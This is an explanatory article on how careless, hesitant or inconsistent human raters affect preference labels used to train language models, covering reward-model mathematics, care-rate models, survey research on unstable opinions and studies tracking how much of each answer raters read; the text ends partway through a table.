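# Careless and inconsistent human raters in the preference data used to train language models

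## How human choices become a training signal

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. It can then continue almost any document, including rude, false and useless ones. Developers therefore train it further to make it a good assistant. Much of this further training relies on people, called raters, who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Each recorded choice is called a label. The best-known way to train a model on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

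A rater who reads both answers to the end produces the same kind of label as one who skims the opening lines or clicks at random to finish a batch. Some raters would choose the other answer if they saw the same pair a week later. Carelessness is one cause of inconsistent labels. Others are near-ties, where the answers are so close in quality that either choice is reasonable, raters who have no real opinion, and differences in taste. All of these look the same in the data, as one answer marked over another.

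### From two answers to a label

A preference pair consists of a prompt (whatever a user typed) and two candidate answers. The answers usually come from a language model, either the same model run twice, since its output varies between runs, or two versions being compared. The rater sees both answers together and clicks a button to choose one.

Collection methods vary, and they affect what a label can mean. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, gathered roughly 160,000 labels through live chat. Raters wrote whatever they liked to the model. At each turn they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. A typical chat yielded about four labels. For most of the collection, raters picked the more helpful and honest reply. For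 the rest, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

Anthropic's buttons also let raters show how strongly they preferred one reply, and Anthropic asked them to click near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad. The team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. This removed some near-ties if raters used the buttons as asked, but any hesitant choices that remained counted as much as emphatic ones.

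Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built cheap simulated raters for *AlpacaFarm* and compared them with real ones. They gave raters four options, from "Response 1 is better" through two "slightly better" choices to "Response 2 is better". Some pairs differed only in punctuation. Raters chose a "slightly better" option about 18% of the time, and the researchers merged those answers with the firm ones for training.

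To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers at once, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Software then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, giving 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. One hurried ranking can therefore add up to 36 labels with correlated errors to the dataset. Pairs from one ranking were also so strongly correlated that shuffling them in with the others made the reward model overfit after a single pass, so the team had to keep each ranking's pairs together as one training example.

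### From labels to a reward model

During training a language model produces far more answers than people could ever judge, so developers build a stand-in for the raters. This is the reward model: it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score. Scores have to be connected to choices somehow, and the usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

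P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 raters should choose A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices look as probable as possible. In practice that means making this quantity, the loss, small on average over all the labels:

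loss = −log P(rater prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one)

With the scores above, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, for a label favouring A and −log 0.27, or 1.31, for a label favouring B. Each label also changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the reward model had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 for a label favouring A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a label favouring B, which narrows it. The less expected label therefore moves the scores about 2.7 times as far, whether the rater noticed a real flaw in A or never read it. If 73 labels in a hundred favour A, the two effects balance (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap settles at 1.

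Under this formula, a split among raters can only mean that the two answers are fairly close, because there is no separate term for carelessness. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' predicted probabilities with raters' real choices. The match was very good for the model trained only on helpfulness labels, and the model trained on the full mixture was slightly under-confident. This check is useful, but it measures how well the scores predict raters' choices, including careless ones.

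The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues had human rankings for 33,000 prompts and ran this step on another 31,000 without human labels. They also subtracted a penalty that grew as the language model drifted from its starting point, because a language model trained to raise its score will learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. A simpler alternative, best-of-n selection, generates n answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

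Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labels. Dubois and colleagues explain that DPO maximizes the probability of those labels under the same Bradley-Terry formula. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which is about the role raters' judgments should play in training, accordingly treats DPO and RLHF together for nearly all of its analysis. A careless label enters training in much the same way under both methods.

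The method still works despite these problems. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The people who supplied the labels disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of pairs.

### Who the raters are, and what they were paid

Crowd workers do small tasks on open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually at a fixed price per task. Contractors work on one project for weeks or months, often by the hour, through freelance sites such as Upwork or labelling companies such as Scale AI. For questions in programming, medicine or law, developers hire people with the relevant training. Some labels come from unpaid visitors to public websites like Arena, where anyone can ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer.

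OpenAI's 2022 project used about 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They judged answers to other people's prompts, so they had to guess what each prompt's writer had wanted, whereas Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts.

Anthropic relied heavily on Mechanical Turk for its preference data. The company invited US workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification and found that roughly 20 of them were producing about 80% of the data. It chose whom to keep mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and did not filter workers on the quality of their labels. Later it had about 30 regular workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk half still supplied 80 to 85% of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they took on more work and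 partly because of how they were paid. Upwork workers could be paid by the hour, while Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge "incentivized quicker conversations". The company aimed to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate when slower models made tasks take longer.

The results show some sign of limited effort by raters. In its longer instructions, Anthropic asked raters to check specific claims and be suspicious of any web link, since the model often invented them. Raters still often preferred replies with links that led nowhere. The researchers said they had not expected much fact-checking, but checking a link takes only one click.

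AlpacaFarm paid its raters, 16 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test, $0.25 for each pair of answers they compared. The pairs came in batches of 15. The researchers expected a pair to generally take no more than a minute, and at one minute per pair a rater would earn $15 an hour. The median rater earned $21 an hour, which works out to 84 pairs an hour, or about 43 seconds to read an instruction and two answers and choose between them.

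Spending 43 seconds on a pair was probably not careless for those answers. The model that wrote them averaged 278 characters per answer on the project's test instructions, perhaps 50 words, and most adults could read two such answers in under half a minute. If the answers were 500 words each, 43 seconds would not be enough to read even one of them properly. These pay terms date from 2022 and 2023 and are little guide to what raters earn now, but they show how paying per pair rewards speed, since a worker who halves the time spent on each pair doubles the hourly wage.

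### Why inconsistency is hard to see

OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most of its comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason. With a fixed budget, each second label on an old pair takes the place of a first label on a new one. AlpacaFarm spent $3,000 on 10,000 pairs at 25 cents a label, which is also enough for only about one label per pair. Two labels can contradict each other only if they are on the same pair, so a dataset with one label per pair contains no contradictions of this kind, however erratic its raters were.

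Researchers who pay for extra labels can measure two kinds of agreement. Between-rater agreement is how often different raters make the same choice on the same pair. Repeat agreement, also known as test-retest or intra-rater agreement, is how often one rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again later. Measuring both helps distinguish carelessness from differences in taste. Attentive raters with different tastes will disagree with each other but still repeat their own choices, whereas a rater who clicks at random will not reliably match other raters or their own earlier choices.

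Raw percentage agreement overstates raters' reliability, because two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing two raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters, with graded scales and with items that some raters skipped.

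OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, a kappa of 0.26 on the same assumption. They called this agreement poor but suspected that the sample was an unlucky one. They also found that raters who steered conversations towards difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. This is a reason not to read 63% as a measure of carelessness, since doing so would penalize the most engaged raters.

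A reward model's accuracy doesn't help identify the cause either. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have. Their wrong predictions could come from careless clicks, near-ties, differences of taste or failures of the model, in any proportion.

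Repeat agreement comes closer to isolating the rater, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable on a repeat test, even if the researchers meant something else. Their larger criticism is that RLHF assumes raters have preferences about the answers and that the task captures them, while most research focuses on what happens to the labels afterwards. Dubois and colleagues did at least treat inconsistency as a normal feature of human labels, and flipped a quarter of their simulated labels to imitate it.

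### Where human labels still matter in 2026

Developers now have other sources of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistical point of view, describes two. An AI judge can compare the answers in place of a person, which is much cheaper but passes on the judge's biases. For some tasks, a program can instead check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Preference labels are hardest to replace when someone has to decide whether advice is sensible or an explanation is clear.

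Human choices are still used for tasks without checkable answers, sometimes indirectly. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains AI judges for such tasks to reproduce human rankings of pairs of answers. The statistical survey also covers work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones, which makes each human label matter more.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" first among the ways that workers on outside data platforms help improve its models, ahead of safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges. That total includes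 deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave, so it is a better measure of the operation's size than of the number of preference labels. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most model providers as depending heavily on RLHF but disclosing little about it, so outsiders cannot tell what share of a current model's training rests on human choices.

Developers who collect no labels can still depend on labels collected by others. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, applies reinforcement learning without new annotation. It uses the prompts from Anthropic's 2022 collection but not the Mechanical Turk workers' choices, and it gets every reward from an existing public reward model. Any errors that reward model picked up from its own training labels carry over into the rewards used to train the new model.

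## A mathematical model of careless answering, and what it cannot tell apart

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for carelessness, which the Bradley-Terry formula lacks. In this model, a rater judges some pairs with full attention and chooses at random on the rest. Few people rate like this, but the model lets researchers estimate how often raters were paying attention from how often they repeat their own choices. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions that researchers cannot check with the same data.

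### The care rate

Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the share of pairs that a rater judges with full attention. This is the care rate. For a given pair, let p be the chance that a careful rater picks answer A. Then

P(rater picks A) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If nine careful raters in ten would pick A and η is 0.6, A wins 74% of the time rather than 90%. Coin flips pull every split towards 50-50 but don't change which response is preferred overall, so a developer who collected fifty labels on this pair would almost certainly still find that A is preferred. However, OpenAI and AlpacaFarm mostly collected only one label per pair.

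Liu and colleagues assume that η is the same for every pair, regardless of length or difficulty, which they call a simplification. Their examples of why raters give poor labels are exhaustion and lack of expertise, and they don't assume bad faith. Lack of expertise fits the model awkwardly, because someone who can't program may read two answers about a database closely and still have to guess. The model would count that guess as a coin flip, so a low care rate doesn't always mean that the rater was careless.

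### From repeat agreement to a care rate

To estimate η, researchers can show a rater the same pair twice. Two guesses match half the time. Two careful judgments match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) allows for a careful rater's own wavering. If δ is 0, careful raters always repeat themselves, and if δ is 1, their choices match no more often than guesses do. Liu and colleagues treat attention as fixed for the pair, so the rater is either careful at both showings or guessing at both. Adding the two cases gives

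repeat agreement = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With no wavering (δ = 0), a care rate of η = 0.8 gives 90% agreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer on 68% of them. If δ is again 0, this figure gives η = 0.36, which would mean that these raters guessed on nearly two-thirds of the pairs.

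That is a harsh verdict, and much of it comes from treating attention as fixed for the pair. This makes sense if raters skip the same long technical answers every time they meet them. It makes less sense if attention comes and goes with tiredness or a ringing phone. Suppose instead that attention lapses independently at each showing. The rater is careful both times with probability η², and then the choices match (again with δ at 0). Otherwise at least one choice is a coin flip, and the two match half the time:

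repeat agreement = η² + (1 − η²)/2 = (1 + η²)/2

Now 68% agreement means that η² is 0.36 and η is 0.6. The rater's labels match their stable preference on the 60% of pairs they judged carefully and on half of the other 40%, which makes 80% in all. As a check, two labels agree when both match the preference (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both go against it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which add up to 0.68.

If attention is fixed for the pair, only 68% of labels match the stable preference. The flip rate, the share of labels that are the reverse of a careful judgment, is therefore either 20% or 32%, depending on how attention lapses. A third showing would not distinguish the two versions, because both predict three identical choices on 52% of pairs. With four showings, the predicted share of pairs with identical choices is 44% if attention is fixed for the pair and 41% if it varies between showings, and researchers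 would need more than a thousand pairs to detect the difference.

The 68% also comes from only 75 comparisons, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 57% to 79%. In the version of the model with independent lapses, that range corresponds to a care rate between 0.39 and 0.76. The raters could also answer "about the same", so 50% is only a rough figure for agreement by chance.

Wavering matters even more. Each row of this table is consistent with 68% repeat agreement:

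| How often two careful judgments match | δ | Care rate if attention is fixed for the pair | Care rate if attention lapses independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 68% | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, the raters read every answer properly but changed their minds on about a third of the pairs. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, since a fully committed rater should be fairly consistent over time. That is plausible for pairs with a clear winner but much less so for close ones, and we can't check it from repeat agreement alone.

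### Low effort that blurs differences

Skimming is probably more common than coin-flipping. A skimmer notices that one answer is in the wrong language and misses a wrong date in the fourth paragraph. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out a second model that suits this kind of rater better. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but multiplies the difference in quality by an effort level θ (theta) between 0 and 1:

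P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r(A) − r(B))))

At θ = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and at θ = 0 every choice is a coin flip. In between, low effort makes every pair look closer than it is. The two models give similar results on hard pairs and different ones on easy pairs:

| Quality gap, r(A) − r(B) | Careful rater picks A | Coin-flip model, η = 0.6 | Blurring model, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
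| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 80% | 98% |

A rater who answers at random on 40% of pairs gets 20% of even the most obvious ones wrong, whereas a skimmer makes almost no mistakes on those. The choice of model therefore affects what a developer should expect from a test of easy questions. A skimmer will do well on it but still give poor labels on pairs whose answers differ more subtly.

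The blurring model also has an identification problem, meaning that different causes can produce the same data. θ and the quality gap enter the formula only as a product, so halving θ, the rater's effort, has the same effect on the labels as halving every gap. A developer with labels from only one rater therefore cannot tell whether the rater was inattentive or the pairs were close in quality.

### Why close pairs hide carelessness

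The coin-flip model has a similar difficulty with near-ties. When p is exactly 1/2, the care rate drops out of the formula. A careful rater and one who flips a coin both pick A half the time, so no number of single labels on such pairs can distinguish them. Slightly uneven pairs are nearly as uninformative. If 55% of careful raters would pick A, a rater with a care rate of 0.6 picks it 53% of the time, and it takes about 2,500 labels to distinguish that difference from chance. If 95% would pick A, the same rater picks it 77% of the time, and roughly two dozen labels are enough.

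Near-ties seem to be common. Liu and colleagues measured how lopsided preferences were in four public datasets, using either a dataset's own preference probabilities or those of a calibrated preference model. In every dataset except Skywork, most pairs had no clear winner. This evidence is partly circular, though, because careless labels pull observed preferences towards 50-50. A preference model fitted to careless human labels will therefore make pairs look closer than a careful reader would find them.

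A careful rater can also be unsure about a pair. Suppose a rater reads both answers fully each time and picks A four times out of five. Repeat agreement is again 68%. On that pair, this rater produces the same pattern of labels as one who firmly prefers A but has a care rate of 0.6, and showing them the pair more times would not distinguish them. Pairs where one answer is plainly better would distinguish them, because the attentive rater almost always picks the better answer while the careless one still gets it wrong 20% of the time. This is one reason Liu and colleagues want test questions to have near-certain answers.

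The two raters also need different treatment. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be defensible. But a 75-25 split gives repeat agreement of only 62.5%, so a developer who removed every rater scoring below 65% would also remove people who had honestly reported close calls.

Near-ties don't always produce random choices, either. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in which people adjusted pairs of options until they considered them equally good. One pair might be two typists, one faster and the other more accurate. When people later had to choose, they tended to pick the option that was better on the quality they considered more important. A rater who breaks ties in favour of accuracy could likewise score very well on a repeat test while barely preferring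 one answer to the other, so high repeat agreement is weak evidence of a strong preference.

A developer who compares raters with an expert can mistake a difference of taste for carelessness. In the model of Liu and colleagues, expected agreement with the expert is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how closely the rater's careful preferences match the expert's and η measures the rater's attentiveness. A fully attentive rater with c = 0.4 and a half-attentive rater with c = 0.8 both agree with the expert 70% of the time. Repeat tests avoid this confusion, but they don't show why a rater's answers are inconsistent.

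### Opinions that may not exist

Political scientists met the same puzzle earlier in opinion surveys. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in January and June 1980. Only 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, when about 30% could have done so by chance. Of the people who took a side on relations with Russia in both interviews, about 76% took the same side.

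In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that this kind of instability arises because many people have no meaningful opinion on the question but politely choose an option anyway, almost at random. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Like the care-rate model, Converse's explanation divides answers into a stable part and a random part. But in his explanation the random part comes from people who may have listened to the question and had no view on it, and better pay or closer monitoring would not give them one.

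Other researchers, Zaller and Feldman recount, rejected this and argued that people do have stable attitudes but vague survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman found both accounts inadequate and proposed a third, in which most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind at the moment. A Cold War experiment supports their account. When interviewers asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37% of people agreed. That figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Random answering can't explain the difference, because it moves a percentage towards 50 and never past it.

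All three theories predict unstable answers, so instability alone does not favour any of them. It took a change in the order of the questions to show that the answers depended on what people had just been thinking about.

Psychologists have found similar effects in choices about money. Slovic describes a study at a Las Vegas casino that offered people two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. One gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals, including by raising the stakes. Some finally succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

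Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, based on whatever the question makes prominent. Carelessness doesn't explain the casino results well, because the inconsistencies ran mostly in one direction and persisted despite strong incentives. If raters also construct their preferences this way, the same careful rater could choose one of two answers but give the other a higher score when asked to score each.

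It is uncertain how much of this applies to preference pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues, who brought these ideas into the debate about RLHF, point out that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than giving a view on an abstract policy. Most people can tell working code from broken code. Rating is more like answering a policy question when raters judge political neutrality, emotional support or how harmful a request is.

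### Sorting the causes by hand

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to sort real inconsistencies by cause. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, for cases where the same person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and placed each in one of four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example from the data |
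|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: a judgment built on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion about the task, or not reading | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

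The researchers would treat each category differently, discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, fixing the task or screening raters where there are artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

Carelessness has no row of its own and appears only as one possible reason for an artifact, so the 9% share of artifacts is a poor estimate of how much carelessness there was. The researchers inferred the cause mainly from the content. They classified a case as a non-attitude if they saw no plausible basis for a preference, and they suspected that the rater had not read the reply if it was an obvious failure that still got a decent score. But a rater dragging a slider at random would also produce scores like 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting. Another case classified as a non-attitude was an accurate explanation of geocaching rules that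 one person scored 89 and then 15. Raters have a good reason to prefer a correct explanation, so a lapse of attention seems at least as likely as a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that inattention explains all the inconsistencies. They reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks (items that tell the rater which option to select) and who are consistent on unambiguous items, and that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording. This is decent evidence that inattention is not the only cause, but it does not show that inattention is a minor one, because a rater can pass a check and stop paying attention ten minutes later, and dull content may well get less attention than interesting content.

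Their evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. But carelessness could also produce this gap, because random positions on a 100-point slider average about 50, and careless raters would therefore score lower than careful ones if the careful average was well above 50.

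### Shortcuts that pass a repeat test

Raters can save effort in ways other than flipping a coin. In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick described satisficing, in which people who face a laborious question settle for an answer that is good enough. Some consider the relevant information incompletely or with a bias, and others don't consider it at all. A common strategy is to take the first option that seems reasonable. A rater might read the left-hand answer, find it acceptable and click on it.

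A habit of this kind can be very consistent. A rater who reads nothing and always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice when shown the same pairs again, so the formula gives a care rate of 1, the best possible score. Swapping the order of the two answers makes no difference, because the rater still picks the longer one.

A rater who always picks the left-hand answer also scores 100% if the pairs return in the same order. If the researchers swap the order, this rater chooses the other answer every time and agreement falls to zero, which would not happen with a coin-flipper over more than a few pairs. If the order is random at each showing, agreement is about 50%, and researchers have to check which side the rater clicked to tell them from a coin-flipper. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore list randomized order as a test for satisficing.

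Many careless raters probably mix real judgments with shortcuts, which makes the formula misleading in a less obvious way. Suppose that each time a rater sees a pair, they have an independent 50% chance of judging it carefully and otherwise pick the longer answer. Suppose also that on careful reading they would prefer the shorter answer in 40% of pairs. Repeat agreement is then 80%, from which the formula gives a care rate of 0.77 and a flip rate of about 11%. The true care rate is 0.5 and the true flip rate is 20%. All the wrong labels favour the longer answer, so they don't cancel out as coin flips would. To catch this rater, researchers need pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

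## How much of the answers raters read

In the coin-flip model, a rater either judges a pair with full attention or guesses. Recordings of raters at work show that many fall in between, choosing before they have finished reading both answers. It is harder to tell whether this makes the labels worse, because a rater can have a good reason to stop early.

### Uncovering the text with a mouse

The most detailed record comes from de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They built a rating page that blurred all the text except what lay under the mouse cursor, so raters had to move the mouse along the lines to read. The page logged which words they uncovered and for how long. Eye trackers record reading more directly, but they need special equipment and usually a laboratory visit. Psychologists had already found that the mouse method picks up normal reading habits,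 such as skipping and rereading words.

The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each received $3 for completing a tutorial and judging ten preference pairs. The 1,000 pairs came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 collection, and three raters judged each one. The researchers named the resulting dataset PreferRead.

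The researchers measured word coverage, the share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 milliseconds. Raters covered 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompts. The researchers expected coverage well below 100% even from careful raters, because readers barely pause on words like "a" and "the" and don't need to study the labels that mark who is speaking.

An eye-tracking study gives some idea of how much attentive people read. For the *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory, all with at least a master's degree. Each participant judged 30 pairs of answers and could skip prompts on unfamiliar subjects. They read and rated the two answers one at a time, then chose between them. The answers averaged only 58 words, yet the participants' eyes never settled on about half of the words.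 Software matched each pause to the nearest word, so it may have wrongly counted some words as skipped. Even so, few people need to skim an answer that short, and PreferRead's 55% looks fairly normal by comparison.

PreferRead is a poor guide to how raters read long answers, though. To spare raters very long texts, the researchers left out items above the 90th percentile in word count. The remaining answers averaged under 150 words, and the longest had 338. A rater comparing two 800-word answers would save far more time by skimming.

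The blur also changes how people read, because raters could not glance ahead at a heading or the last line, as many people do when they skim. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, seven people complained that the mouse tracking slowed their reading, while eight liked it, some because they felt more focused. Slower reading makes an answer harder to finish and better focus makes it easier, so we can't tell whether these raters read more or less than they would have on an ordinary page.

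### Where raters stop

PreferRead's raters rarely skipped words near the start of an answer and skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answers they rejected and 15.6 in the answers they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognize the worse answer early and read less of it. Both averages are much lower than 45% of a typical answer, which would be about 60 words, so they must be based on a narrower definition of skipping than the coverage figure.

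In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people reading unblurred text. Workers on Mechanical Turk picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. They then scored one model's answers or compared two models' answers side by side. About ten times a second, software logged the mouse's position and estimated from the webcam where the worker was looking. The final dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers.

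On average, these workers gave the most attention to the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but on long answers they spent more of their time near the beginning. Habits varied a lot between people. Some read at a steady rate to the end, while others read to a certain point and turned back. When the researchers grouped the gaze records by shape, one group consisted of people who barely read the answer.

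This was after the researchers had removed the least convincing workers. Of the original 83, they flagged 39 whose webcams recorded too little gaze on the answers or who viewed too few of the characters. After also reading the workers' summaries of their conversations, they removed 24 people, who had done only 9.4% of the tasks. A bad webcam can produce a low gaze count, so the number flagged is not a count of careless workers.

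Workers tended to read further into the answers they preferred, and this pattern helped predict their choices. Models given only the question and the two answers predicted about 55% of choices correctly, barely better than guessing. A model that used the gaze and mouse records reached 64%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the questions they later tested on. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

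Raters may stop reading an answer because it is clearly worse, or they may choose the other answer because it is the only one they read properly. Neither study can show which of these happened. In the second case, the label would depend partly on which answer the rater read first. PreferRead provides some evidence that this was not common, since its raters showed no tendency to choose the first or second answer. If many of them had read one answer, liked it and clicked, they would probably have favoured the first.

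In an eye-tracking study, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that participants spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers. Raters could easily do this and still skip the ends of bad answers, because a clumsy or wrong sentence can take longer to read even when the reader thinks poorly of it. The study is also limited as a test of whether raters stop early. "Rejected" refers to the original dataset's labels, not the participants' own choices, and the answers were short and appeared one at a time, so participants had little reason to abandon one halfway.

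### Reading more did not mean agreeing more

In PreferRead, average coverage was 58% when two raters agreed and 57% when they disagreed, a difference well within chance. If skimming produced random labels, raters who disagreed should have read less than raters who agreed.

Suppose raters guessed on one judgment in five, and covered 30% of the words when they guessed and 64% when they didn't. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% raw agreement when both options are equally common. Guesses would then be more common among disagreements, and by a rough calculation, coverage there would be nearly four percentage points lower than among agreements. Three raters on each of 1,000 pairs give about 3,000 comparisons between raters, probably enough to detect a gap of that size. The result is therefore good evidence that this group did not do much low-coverage guessing.

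The other measures suggest that disagreement came more from hesitation than from haste. Raters who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. They also moved between the prompt and the answers slightly more often, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. We would expect this behavior from conscientious people choosing between answers of nearly equal quality.

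Re-reading was associated with higher agreement. A section counted as re-read if the rater left it and later came back for at least one second, which happened in 54% of trials. Raters returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected answer in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% looked last at the answer they chose, perhaps as a final check before submitting.

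De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of labels. That is a fair conclusion about agreement, but raters can agree on an inaccurate label. Two raters who read only the opening lines may agree because the same opening impressed them both. The researchers had also discarded trials with coverage below 10%, about 1.9% of the total, before they ran the comparison. Some of those trials were probably accidental clicks, but they would also have included the most extreme skimming.

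Close reading doesn't guarantee a sensible choice either. One prompt in the dataset asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other drifted into the claim that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon". A rater lingered on that phrase and still chose the answer containing it.

### How long a judgment takes

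Researchers can log how long each judgment takes without special equipment, and some have done so for much longer texts. To estimate how much of an answer a rater could have read, they need to compare that time with a typical reading speed. Adults silently read roughly 240 words of English a minute, though this varies with the reader and the difficulty of the text.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. A pair averaged about 1,070 words, which takes about four and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The median time spent on a pair was 5.2 minutes, so the typical rater had time to read both stories in full and about 45 seconds left to answer six questions about them.

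CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, recorded an even longer average of 419 seconds when raters only had to choose between two long answers to a difficult question about a document. The average rose only to 455 seconds when raters also had to highlight the passages they liked and disliked and give reasons. The researchers attribute the small increase to the fact that choosing already required raters to read and weigh both answers carefully.

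*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports rating times for shorter texts. Its 94 Prolific participants rated the same chatbot answers either as text or as speech, and those given text took 79 seconds per pair on average.

| Raters | Material | Time per pair | Words readable in that time at 240 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm's crowd workers | An instruction and two answers of perhaps 50 words each | About 43 seconds | 170 |
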